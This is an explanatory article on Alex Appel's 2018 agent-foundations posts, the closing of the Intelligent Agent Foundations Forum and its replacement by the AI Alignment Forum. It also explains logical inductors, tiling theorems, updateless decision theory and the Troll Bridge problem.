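# Alex Appel (Diffractor) and the last year of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

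## The forum's last year, its replacement, and the ideas its posts relied on

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) was a public website for mathematical research on how an artificial agent should reason and make decisions and how its developers could give it the goals they intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, opened it in March 2015 and gave it up in late 2018, when the AI Alignment Forum took its place. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, was one of its last active writers.

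MIRI announced the forum on 18 March 2015, after a small group had used it privately for several months to work on the problems in MIRI's technical agenda. In his welcome post, Patrick LaVictoire described the aim as finding foundations for an agent's goals that would still hold in a machine that was better than its developers at general problem-solving and could modify itself or build successors. In early articles, Paul Christiano treated stable self-improvement as a research problem, and Nate Soares explained why an agent cannot choose well just by conditioning on "the agent takes action a". Appel was still working on both questions three years later.

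MIRI already had readers on LessWrong, a community site about human rationality. In the launch thread, *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the organisers explained that they wanted a second site because academics sent to LessWrong wondered why the decision theory appeared alongside polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Some readers disliked the narrow scope. The welcome post at first discouraged anything that nobody could yet formalise. After complaints, the organisers softened this to "non-technical philosophizing", but still discouraged posts about general advances in AI and machine learning. One commenter called the result an "anti-rationalist ivory tower", arguing that theory and engineering advance together and that proofs about agents with unlimited computing power might have no bearing on the patchwork of techniques that would produce real AI. Someone working for MIRI replied that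 the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, and that it is hard to say much about the limited case before making progress on the unlimited one. Appel's posts mostly follow this reasoning, though he often tried to reduce the computing power required.

### Appel's posts of 2018

Several of the posts concern logical inductors, which are algorithms that put changing probabilities on mathematical sentences.

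- *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*: a way to assign probabilities to unproved sentences that also learns rules about them.
- *Musings on Exploration*: whether an agent should sometimes act at random in order to learn.
- *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*: why a logical inductor has to keep changing its probabilities.
- *Doubts about Updatelessness*: a challenge to the idea that an agent should choose as if it had not yet learned what it knows.
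- *Two Notions of Best Response* (26 May): what it means for one player's move to be the best reply to the others'.
- *Logical Inductor Lemmas* (26 May): auxiliary results.
- *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* (6 June): computable devices that answer questions about programs which can consult the same device.
- *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* (14 June): whether an agent built on a logical inductor can trust its future choices.

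Appel wrote quickly and pointed out the weak spots himself, as in *Further Progress*, which is about logical uncertainty, the state of a reasoner that has not had time to work out whether a sentence is true. An earlier proposal, the Demski prior, draws sentences at random and keeps each one that does not contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection. A modified version draws programs that print whole lists of sentences, so that an infinite set of axioms can be added at once with positive probability. Both versions need an oracle to check for contradictions, because no algorithm can do this in general. The Eisenstat prior needs no oracle. By a time known in advance, its process has almost certainly produced either a given sentence φ or its negation ¬φ, so a computer can estimate φ's probability by running the process many times.

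Appel wanted to keep that guarantee and add learning. His procedure maintains a pool of programs, each of which reads a string of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a set time. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a new program, and admit it to the pool if it accepts everything in the history so far.
2. Draw a sentence φ, and throw out every program that runs over time or rejects both φ and ¬φ as the next entry.
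3. Add φ or ¬φ at random, with odds given by the total weight of the programs that favour each, then throw out the programs on the losing side.

If one feeds the procedure true theorems instead of letting it decide by coin flip, a program that tracks a real regularity stays in the pool permanently, and the combined weight of the programs that disagree with it shrinks towards zero. Appel called this part of the post "handwaving", and in an update he reported a flaw in it. One of the rules he relied on for logical consistency can end up rejecting both φ and ¬φ, so the prior comes to predict that the rule will eventually lapse. He proposed a fix, with very loose bounds on the running time. He had also considered calling the prior the "Eisenstat-Appel Prior", but had heard that naming things after oneself was in bad taste.

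The June post on oracles deals with a related problem, how a program can reason about other programs as powerful as itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a randomised program will output, even if that program can call the same oracle, and it avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. Appel wanted a version that a computer could run, which means restricting the questions to short-running programs. He showed why the obvious restriction, to programs that finish in polynomial time, fails. A program with input *n* can simulate a very long computation for *n* steps and, if the computation has not finished, ask the oracle what the same program would do given a far larger number as input. Writing down a large number takes few digits, so the time allowance can grow exponentially at each call, and the chain of calls can eventually simulate any computation, however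 long.

Appel's patch limits every call in the chain to the time bound of the first. Using this patch, he sketched a proof that a machine with such an oracle can carry out a long computation in limited memory by passing the half-finished work from call to call. He also sketched a proof that the machine can determine in a single query whether any of a huge number of random strings would make a program accept. He said the theorems took about two hours. A reader replied that the argument for the existence of these oracles was not yet rigorous, though probably repairable, and that the first proof was unclear.

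### The move to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum

By then much of the discussion was happening elsewhere. MIRI's May 2017 newsletter (2017) listed three new posts under a separate IAFF heading, including one about obstacles to a decision theory based on logical inductors. MIRI's *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018) instead listed new work under "research write-ups and discussions". The change of heading is only slight evidence that discussion was moving away from the forum, but the forum's own writers had noticed this too.

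On 30 June 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who used the forum, posted *Meta: IAFF vs LessWrong*. She wrote that many or even most researchers now seemed to post on LessWrong instead, which troubled her for two reasons. She had hoped that IAFF would eventually attract the whole field of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), well beyond MIRI's circle, and a move to LessWrong seemed like a step in the opposite direction. Her second complaint, which was practical and which she thought more serious, was that LessWrong had no way to show only the posts on alignment. She caught up on reading during breaks from her own work, and now had to search through a long list of unrelated posts to find the relevant ones. She asked for a filter soon, or at least for links on IAFF.

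Rohin Shah replied that his Alignment Newsletter linked to nearly everything relevant, but with a delay of up to two weeks. Another writer had never posted or linked anything on IAFF, assuming the site was for "pages of equations", and promised to start adding links. A third had come to want everybody on LessWrong, so that people from different backgrounds would meet each other's interests, and agreed that the rebuilt site needed the old one's tags. The second reply seems the most telling, because a specialist site can put off people who work on the same problems but feel unready for it, without its regulars ever finding out.

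Ten days later, on 10 July, Raymond Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) that the teams behind LessWrong and IAFF had been discussing a replacement for several months. Arnold gave as reasons that the old site was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. Arnold also wrote that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment and that people who took different approaches needed to communicate with each other, which was close to Kosoy's first concern. The new forum would run on LessWrong's software. Administrators would invite members, and only members could comment on the forum itself, but every post would also appear on LessWrong, where anyone could reply.

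Some LessWrong users objected at once. One hated the "explicit status stratification" of giving approved people their own badge and votes, but liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of special-purpose sites. Another had no interest in technical AI discussion and wanted a way to hide it, the opposite of the filter Kosoy had requested. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for LessWrong, soon added a view that showed only Alignment Forum posts.

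People who wrote mathematics had more mundane problems with the new editor. One user who relied heavily on LaTeX, the standard language for typesetting equations, found that an equation containing only macros became invisible and impossible to edit, and that changing one copy of a pasted equation silently changed the other. IAFF articles had been written in plain text, so users could draft them in another editor and paste them in. Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, answered the reports one by one and soon added LaTeX support to the site's plain-text editor.

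As the beta opened, participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme spent 10 July writing up their ideas, and more than twenty posts appeared on LessWrong within about seven hours. The organisers had expected far fewer, since the previous year's exercise had produced about two. Several readers complained that they could not digest so much at once. Appel's *Conditioning, Counterfactuals, Exploration, and Gears* was one of that day's posts.

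The finished site opened on 29 October 2018. Habryka, in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), described how the two sites fitted together:

- The software automatically copied every new post or comment on the Alignment Forum to LessWrong, and one account worked on both.
- Members could promote a post or comment from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. In the beta this had been a job for administrators.
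- Each site kept its own karma, the score that readers' votes produce. LessWrong displayed both scores, so that a reader could see what the specialists thought of a post as well as what everyone thought.
- The software would recommend people for membership if members often promoted their work and voted it up.

The same announcement included a plan for Habryka's team to shut down IAFF over the following weeks, after importing all its content and forwarding the old addresses to the new ones. Contributors received an email about claiming their work, but some evidently never did, because a few old posts still carry placeholder names such as "IAFF-User-4". The imported posts remained in use. In August 2026, for example, someone writing about probability linked to Appel's *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*.

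The design gave specialists a filtered page with their own votes, and newcomers a place to comment and be noticed. According to the statement of purpose quoted in the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*, the developers wanted one hub where the field's top researchers could discuss new ideas and new contributors could find a way in. Membership remained small, at 50 to 100 people, and the developers meant it to grow slowly. The specialists don't seem to have minded the link with LessWrong. Of the 34 people who answered a survey of beta invitees, only one expected to contribute less because of it, and the average answer leaned slightly towards contributing more. The survey didn't include people who had already left the old forum.

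Points and comments on LessWrong are very weak evidence of whether Appel's work found more readers after the move. On the site's *Tiling Agents* page, his June post on logical inductors has 4 points and no comments, while its August sequel, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, has 14 points and 8 comments. But the posts have different contents, and readers may be more likely to correct a "preliminary attempt" than a list of obstacles. LessWrong's readers also saw the June post as part of an imported archive, when it was no longer new. Points and comments don't reliably rise together either. Kosoy's complaint has one point and nine comments, and Appel's post of 10 July has 28 points and one comment.

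### Logical inductors, tiling and decision theories

Ordinary probability theory is of little use to a reasoner that is unsure about mathematics, because it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed an alternative in the paper *Logical Induction* (2016). According to the paper's summary, which opens the walkthrough *Logical induction incomplete*, their algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time.

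The probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so a price of 0.7 means a probability of 70%. A theorem prover slowly lists what it has proved. A trader is a betting strategy that works out on each day *n*, in time polynomial in *n*, what to buy and sell at the current prices. Let *V*ₙ(*W*) be the net value of all its trades up to day *n* if *W* is the correct way of marking sentences true or false. The trader exploits the market if the values *V*ₙ(*W*), taken over every day *n* and every *W* that the prover has not ruled out by day *n*, are bounded below but not above. It then risks a limited loss for an unlimited gain. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit.

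Under this condition, the prices of any easily generated sequence of theorems must approach 1 ahead of their proofs, even if the proofs get longer and longer. If the prices stayed near one half, a trader could buy a few shares, wait for the prover to settle them, and repeat without end. Garrabrant and colleagues also showed that the price of each sentence converges, and that the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution.

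An agent tiles if, when free to rewrite itself or build a successor, it has no reason to abandon its own way of deciding. Early work on tiling considered agents that act only on proofs, which are limited by a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose that agent A builds agent B, which will take an action once it has proved that the action achieves their shared goal. A cannot foresee what B will prove, so, according to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, A would need to show for every formula φ that if B can prove φ, then φ is true. If both agents use the same proof system and □φ means "φ is provable", A needs to show □φ → φ for every φ.

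Löb's theorem makes this impossible. nLab's *Löb's theorem* states that to prove a proposition, it is enough to prove it under the assumption that it is provable. So a system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. If a system vouched for all its own proofs, it would prove this implication with "0 = 1" as φ, and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. A consistent agent can vouch for a weaker system, but then each successor has to be weaker than the agent that made it. Logical inductors offered a possible way out because they use probabilities and can have high confidence in their own later prices without a proof that those prices are right.

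The remaining terms concern how an agent should choose. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Their recommendations differ in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a thousand dollars in plain view. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the thousand. CDT recommends taking both, because the agent's choice can't change what is already in the box. EDT recommends leaving the thousand, because doing so is strong evidence that the box contains the million.

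An updateless agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning the facts. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside the box, and the predictor puts the million there only for agents who would leave the thousand even after seeing the million. CDT and EDT agents both take everything they see in this version, so they tend to find the box empty. The updateless agent sees the million and leaves the thousand, because it would have wanted to commit to doing so.

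## Whether an agent built on a logical inductor can trust its future choices

An agent that can rewrite itself has to compare a future in which it keeps choosing as it does now with one in which some other program chooses. In his post of 14 June 2018, Appel presented a theorem about when a logical inductor will expect no gain from the other program, and then examined the proof to identify the obstacles it had avoided. He credited the theorem to "Sam" and only the account of the obstacles to himself. The post gives no surname, but Sam is probably Sam Eisenstat, whose prior Appel had tried to extend in *Further Progress*.

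### The June theorem

The agent takes one of two actions, 0 or 1, on each of infinitely many turns. A utility function *U* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the infinite sequence of actions. *U* is computable and continuous, so a long enough opening stretch of actions fixes the utility as closely as one likes. On turn *t* the agent gets two estimates of *U* from its logical inductor. Both assume the actions it has already taken and whatever it will choose later, and they differ only in whether action *t* is 0 or 1. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate, or 0 if they tie. The traders in the inductor's market get a list of the agent's past actions.

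Continuity makes later actions matter less and less. Suppose that action 1 on turn *t* adds 2⁻ᵗ to the utility *U* and action 0 adds nothing. By turn 20 the choice changes *U* by only about a millionth. A logical inductor's estimates become accurate only in the limit, where the difference between any two choices is zero. A theorem that the agent's own choices are at least as good "in the limit" would therefore be true of any agent, however foolish. To avoid this, the actual theorem uses a utility divided by the amount still undecided. In this example, that amount before turn *t* is 2⁻ᵗ + 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ + … = 2¹⁻ᵗ, so the choice changes the rescaled utility by 2⁻ᵗ / 2¹⁻ᵗ = 1/2 on every turn.

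Let *B* be any rival method that picks an action from the turn number alone, in polynomial time. The theorem says that for a fixed number of steps *c*,

*E*ₜ[*U*(past, own choices)] ≳ *E*ₜ[*U*(past, *B* for *c* steps, own choices)]

Here *E*ₜ is the inductor's expectation on turn *t*, and ≳ means "at least as great, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *t* grows". So in the long run the agent expects no gain from letting *B* choose for *c* steps.

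This depends on the assumption that the agent's estimate for "I act" approaches its estimate for "I take this specific action", where the specific action is the one it will in fact take. For example, if the agent expects 0.7 from its best action, its estimate for acting must approach 0.7. The convergence rate must have an efficiently computable bound, and the estimates must converge even after up to *c* recent off-policy steps, meaning actions the agent would not itself have taken.

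The proof establishes trust one step at a time. It assumes that, for a single step, the estimate for acting as usual equals the estimate for the specific action the agent will take. Under the choice rule, this estimate is at least as high as the one for *B*'s action, which the agent can compute now. The agent therefore expects no gain from following *B* for one step.

Next the agent compares following *B* once with following *B* twice. It imagines itself one turn later, having already taken *B*'s first action, and that later agent also expects at least as much from its own choice as from *B*'s. By a theorem in *Logical Induction*, the inductor's present expectation agrees in the limit with what it expects to expect later, so the agent can adopt the later judgement now. Following *B* once is therefore at least as good as following it twice, and not following it at all is at least as good as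 following it once. Each further step adds one more off-policy action to the imagined past, and the argument stops at *c* because the assumption covers no more steps than that. Appel admitted that he had not "super-rigorously" checked the claim that traders would force certain estimates together quickly enough.

### Nine obstacles

Appel then altered parts of the proof to see what broke, and ended with a list of nine obstacles.

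Two of them come from treating utility as a function of action sequences. The agent can recalculate what any other sequence would have earned, as if nothing in the world had predicted its choices. This makes it a CDT agent. It correctly takes $10 when the alternative is $5, which some agents that reason about their own choices fail to do. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, where paying is good news about a disaster but does nothing to prevent one. But, like any CDT agent, it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent would condition on its actions instead, which works badly for long sequences. If each action is a coin flip, a particular run of twenty has a probability of about one in a million. A conditional expectation divides by that probability, which multiplies any error in the numerator by about a million.

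The agent's record of its past causes two more problems. The number of possible histories doubles every turn, and a logical inductor prices sentences about all of them, so the traders may never find the sentences about the history that really happened. The theorem therefore gives the traders a list of those sentences. Appel considered having the agent remember only its last few actions and describe everything earlier as "whatever I did". But if the agent considers following *B* for longer than its memory lasts, its later self will have forgotten when *B* took over and will assume that the forgotten actions were its own choices rather than *B*'s. The agent's trust then extends no further than its memory, however large *c* is. More generally, an agent has less reason to adopt its future opinion if it knows it will have lost information by then.

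The proof also replaces "whatever *B* does" with an explicit list of actions, so the agent has to simulate *B* in full. This rules out any *B* that looks at its environment or depends on the inductor's future prices. Appel called this "a pretty severe restriction", and it excludes the most important case, a successor as powerful as its builder. The agent similarly has to replace "I act" with a specific future action, and Appel doubted that a general proof could rely on that.

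The assumption about "I act" can also be false. Suppose the environment simulates the agent and gives a utility of 0 for the action the simulation picks and 1 for the other. The agent always does what the simulation does, so its expected utility for acting is 0. But when it recalculates past turns, it finds that the action it didn't take would have given 1 every time, so it starts switching between the two until neither looks better. Each action would then give 1 on about half the turns, so each has an expected utility of 1/2, even though acting has an expected utility of 0. Such an agent has a good reason to rewrite itself. If the environment keeps simulating the old program, a successor that always takes action 0 will get an average utility of 1/2 per turn.

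A more ordinary problem is that an agent gets no data about actions it never takes, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about them. Rewriting its own code is likely to be one of these actions.

The last obstacle is the number of steps. Appel imagined a swimmer whose best plan is to swim to a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer believes that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but stays on land because of a slight doubt, at each stroke, about choosing to continue. With 99% confidence in each stroke, and independent doubts, the chance of completing a hundred strokes is only 37%. A logical inductor always has a little of this doubt, because its equalities hold only in the limit. Appel considered letting the number of steps grow with *t*, but the number of equalities would then grow too. If the *t*-th equality takes 2ᵗ turns to become roughly true, and every turn adds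 another equality, there may never be a turn on which enough of them hold.

### The August attempt

Appel tried a different proof two months later, in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018). Here the agent chooses two things on each turn: an action, and the program that will choose on the next turn. A maximiser picks the pair with the highest expected utility conditional on picking it, so it follows EDT. Appel argued that a maximiser will go on choosing maximisers as successors forever, if it breaks ties in their favour and four assumptions hold:

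1. The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the action the agent actually takes. Conditioning makes this easier to satisfy than it was in June. If the environment punishes whatever it predicts, an EDT agent expects 0 from acting and also 0 from each specific action, because taking an action is evidence that the environment predicted it.
2. The environment is fair. Learning that the maximiser picks a certain action and successor is no worse news than learning that another program picks the same pair.
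3. Strategy stealing works, meaning that the agent can compute a rival program's next move and copy it. Appel's example is an environment that rewards the hamster dance. An agent unsure of the steps would gain by handing over to a program that knows them, unless it can look up each move and make it itself.
4. The agent has conditional future-trust. Given some fact, its present estimate of utility equals the estimate that, given the same fact, it expects to make next turn. Appel called this "emphatically false in general", but thought it plausible if the agent is certain to know by next turn whether the fact is true.

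Suppose the agent strictly prefers to hand over to some other program *B*. By the next turn, a maximiser would have worked out which action and successor *B* would pick. It could pick the same pair, which would be worth as much coming from the maximiser as from *B* because the environment is fair. Whatever the maximiser does pick must therefore look at least as good to it. The agent doesn't know yet which pair that will be, but it can reason about "whatever the maximiser picks", because the abstract and the concrete choice have the same expected utility. Conditional future-trust then lets the agent adopt the maximiser's judgement a turn early. The agent therefore expects at least as much utility from handing over to a maximiser as from handing over to *B*, which contradicts the supposition.

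Appel went back over the nine obstacles with this proof in hand.

| Obstacle | How the August proof deals with it |
|---|---|
| CDT's mistakes | Avoids them by conditioning on the action |
| Unstable estimates for long sequences | Looks one step ahead; the agent can copy a good sequence move by move |
| Traders can't find the agent's own history | Defines the past as whatever the chain of successors did, a fix suggested in June |
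| Later selves forget | Leaves this open; future-trust probably fails |
| The agent must simulate its rival in full | Requires only the rival's next move, and only by the next turn |
| The agent must predict its own choice | Works with "whatever I choose" instead |
| Environments that punish the predicted action | Excludes them as unfair |
| No data about rewrites | Helps in part, by assuming that only actions affect utility |
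| Doubt builds up over many steps | Leaves this open by assuming exact equalities, though looking one step ahead may help |

Exploration steps break the argument because they make the agent take actions that it does not consider best. Its next choice might look worse to it than *B*'s, which would remove the contradiction. But without exploration, the agent may be certain that it won't take some action, and conditioning on that action is meaningless because its probability is zero. The guarantees for logical inductors cover only actions whose probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum over all turns is infinite, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Appel noted this "weird tension" and did not resolve it. He was also unsure how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox, in which it should put off pressing a button for as many turns as it can but must press it eventually.

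Appel had hoped for "a good kicking", and one reader went through his assumptions in detail. The reader first thought the fairness assumption was redundant, because a utility that depends only on actions can't depend on how the agent chose them. Appel replied that the environment might contain a fixed predictor of what a maximiser would do. The payoff would still depend only on the actions taken, but learning that a maximiser picks a certain action would lower the payoff one expects from that action. The reader accepted this explanation.

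The objection to conditional future-trust was more serious. A logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its axioms can neither prove nor disprove, so the property can't hold for every fact. Appel answered that he needed it only for facts about the agent's own action, and agreed that the agent would have to learn these by the next turn. He then said he had become less confident in the assumption and would try to work out where it failed. The proof needs this assumption because nothing else in it connects the agent's later judgement to its present one.

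The same reader also thought that Appel was searching the wrong space. Infinite sequences of actions drawn from a finite set form a compact space, in which an agent can get close to the best sequence by checking finitely many opening stretches, but programs have no such structure. Appel proposed to search only a limited set of programs that are sure to halt, though the reader pointed out that all of these might be far from optimal.

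### Later theorems for updateless agents

An updateless agent looks like a better candidate for tiling, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) knew of no published tiling theorem for updateless decision theory (UDT), and in *Understanding Trust* they set out to prove one for each of its two main versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible observation, in one calculation, while UDT 1.0 chooses only the response to the current observation. Both evaluate options using the agent's initial probabilities.

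In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to other observations. For every policy that includes such actions, there is one without them that produces the same outward behaviour. In a fair environment, where only outward behaviour affects utility, the two policies yield the same utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every choice and there is no later self to trust. They wanted a theorem that respects what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had called the Vingean Principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

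UDT 1.0 fits that better but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and otherwise nothing. If it thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, whatever it does now, it will press red. It would do better to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The paper first tries to exclude them with an assumption it calls "bold and unjustifiable", which is so strong that trust follows almost at once.

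In the better theorem, the agent reasons about its own way of deciding. The theorem assumes that the environment is fair, that each self-modification changes only one response, that the agent knows which decision rule it follows, and that its choices for different observations don't interfere with each other. The remaining assumption is Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose that the agent will face two observations, and that one pair of responses has the highest expected utility. The agent conditions on the bare description "my second response is the one that belongs to the best pair", and picks its first response. Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to expect at least as much utility as it would if someone named the best pair outright. The agent needn't know what it will do, but it must know or overestimate how much that will be worth. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your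 next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and conceded that it almost violates the Vingean Principle.

The paper's reference list includes neither of Appel's posts, but Faith in Joint Argmax plays the same role as his equality between "I take an action" and the specific action. It is weaker in that it lets the agent be too optimistic about its own choices. Both proofs need a fair environment. The paper's proof needs no separate assumption about strategy stealing, because each self-modification forces one known response, which the agent could give just as well without modifying itself. It also doesn't need conditional future-trust, the assumption that Appel had come to doubt, because an updateless agent never adopts its later probabilities. The agent does need coherent starting probabilities that can also describe its own expectations, and a logical inductor's early prices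 are unsuitable because they can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues could only conjecture that a modified inductor, based partly on unpublished work by Eisenstat, would be good enough.

Demski has since written a sequel, *Communication & Trust*. In his writing notes (2025), he traces it to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of a UDT agent might communicate with each other. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), he called the result an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work, whereas in the sequel any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

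Demski's essay *Coherent Care*, which collects ideas for a further theorem, discusses what makes a decision problem fair. Under his definition, a fair problem can depend on what the agent would do in any situation, including one that never arises, but not on the agent's source code. This rules out penalties for how a program is written, but it still allows the fixed predictor from Appel's reply to his reader, which has the maximiser's choices built in and never consults the agent.

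*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned follow-up online by June 2026, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. If the agent's estimate falls short of the best pair's value by ε, the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. In a repeated problem where the agent learns from rewards, the average of this error shrinks to zero under some further assumptions.

One version of this result requires the agent to explore by trying every pair of responses infinitely often, but on a shrinking share of turns. Appel's proof could not allow this, because it needs exact maximisation on every turn. The newer theorem is only about averages over time, and exploration that becomes rare enough has no effect on the average. Exploring also helps with the lack of data about rewrites. In a fair environment, a rewrite is worth the same as some pair of ordinary responses, so the agent can learn its value by trying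 that pair, without rewriting its own code. For this to work, the average reward for each pair must stay constant over time, and each rewrite can still change only one response.

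## Whether an agent should sometimes act at random in order to learn

Appel's August proof did not allow exploration steps. He gave other reasons for disliking them in *Musings on Exploration*, a post he labelled "polemical" and "plausibly flawed in some places".

### Why agents explore

In an example from Appel's earlier post *Passing Troll Bridge*, an agent can take $5 or $10, and a trader in its logical inductor bets heavily that wolves will maul the agent if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5. Bets on what would follow from taking the $10 then lapse, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time. An exploration step breaks this cycle by making the agent take the $10 once it is nearly certain that it won't. No wolves appear, and the trader loses its money.

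Agents that act on proofs have a similar rule built in. Such an agent looks for proofs of statements like "if I take this action, I get this much utility", and takes the action with the highest proven utility. If it could prove that it won't take some action, then any statement beginning "if I take this action" would be trivially true, including one that assigns the action a very high utility. The agent would then take the action. So if its proof system is consistent, it can never prove in advance that it won't take a given action. Some designs include this explicitly as the "chicken rule": if the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once.

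An agent that explores only occasionally can still have poor estimates, because dividing by a small probability magnifies errors, as with the long action sequences in the June post. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 if the agent takes the action half the time, but 0.1 if it takes the action one time in a hundred. If two actions differ by 0.05, an error of 0.1 can make the worse one look better. The rare cases may also be unrepresentative, because whatever made the agent act unusually may also have affected the result.

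### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a decision problem built on that last difficulty. An agent can stay on its side of a bridge, for a utility of 0.5, or cross, for a utility of 1. But if it crosses because of an exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent initially expects a utility of 0.3 from crossing. It crosses only when exploring and gets 0 each time, so its estimate falls further and it never chooses to cross, even though a deliberate crossing would give it 1.

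Appel thought this a bad argument against exploration, because one can design a troll to defeat almost any way of exploring. If an agent acts at random on a fixed share of turns, the troll watches for the random actions. Some agents instead overrate actions they have seldom tried and retry neglected ones at a slowly falling rate. The troll then punishes the retries, and an agent that starts with a low enough estimate of crossing gives up on it. Other agents add a bonus to each action for what they would learn from it, so the troll reacts whenever the bonus is large. Even a person might stop crossing if the troll reacted to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual". Randomised trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, and the troll sabotages them. Appel concluded that the problem is unfair and that nobody should expect an agent to do well on it.

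He made one exception, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. A reader objected that this is still randomising, so a troll could target it. Appel replied that he had meant only that Troll Bridge depends on two separate reasons for crossing, a belief that crossing is best and an exploration step, while Thompson sampling has a single rule. But he then saw that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action. If anything, losing the exception helps his case, since it leaves no known method of exploring that a troll can't defeat.

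Demski later described a version that is harder to dismiss. His post *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, gives crossing a utility of 10, staying 0 and an explosion −10. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent can then reason as follows:

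1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so I can't have crossed because it looked better. It must have been the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.

This shows that if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove outright that crossing yields −10, so it never crosses. It would refuse even if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point, so it isn't weighing a risk. A similar argument applies to agents that explore at random. One built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

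An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can avoid the problem if it starts out optimistic. It crosses on the first turn, gets its 10 points and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski called a troll that merely punishes exploration "unfair", so he and Appel agree about the version in *Musings on Exploration*. The logical version worried him more because no starting belief helps, even though the agent could cross safely. The chicken rule is also hard to drop, because without it an agent that can prove it won't take an action can use Löb's theorem to "prove" that the action is bad.

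Appel had already tried to get an agent to cross the bridge. In a standard logical inductor, once a sentence has a proof, a trader can buy any number of shares in it without risk and outweigh every trader betting against it. This is why the agent believes what it has proved, as the second step of the argument requires. *Passing Troll Bridge* limits how many shares a trader can move at once. A rich trader can then start buying when the estimated value of crossing falls below 0.51 and keep it above 0.505, just over the 0.5 for staying. A proof that crossing ends in disaster would no longer be sure to stop the agent, so the argument fails.

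Appel's solution relied on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, although Appel said that every theorem in the original paper still holds for it. He called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected the true one to drop exploration steps. Demski found this kind of looseness about logic "worryingly unprincipled", because tightening it would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions worse. He preferred to give the agent separate estimates of what each action would lead to. These would match its ordinary conditional expectations in practice, but a proof inside a hypothetical wouldn't have to change them. He had not yet worked out how to construct them.

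### Traps and self-modification

Appel's main objection to exploration steps was that some mistakes are permanent. His examples of actions one shouldn't explore were launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent with a 0.1% chance per turn of exploring into such a trap has less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 turns. An agent that explores less and less often is still certain to fall into the trap eventually if its exploration steps are independent, because their probabilities must have an infinite sum.

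The usual decision theory for logical inductors hides this danger by giving each turn its own utility, so a disaster on one turn doesn't reduce the utility of the next. Appel thought it unwise to assume that there are no traps, since the real world has them.

The reader who had objected about Thompson sampling also suggested that an agent could learn mostly from the exploration of simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ can simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same choice and see what happens when the smaller agent explores. Each agent would still have some chance of exploring disastrously, but few would. Appel hadn't thought of this and found it interesting, but answered that it wouldn't make the agent explore any less. The standard rule requires infinitely many exploration steps, whatever the agent has learned from others.

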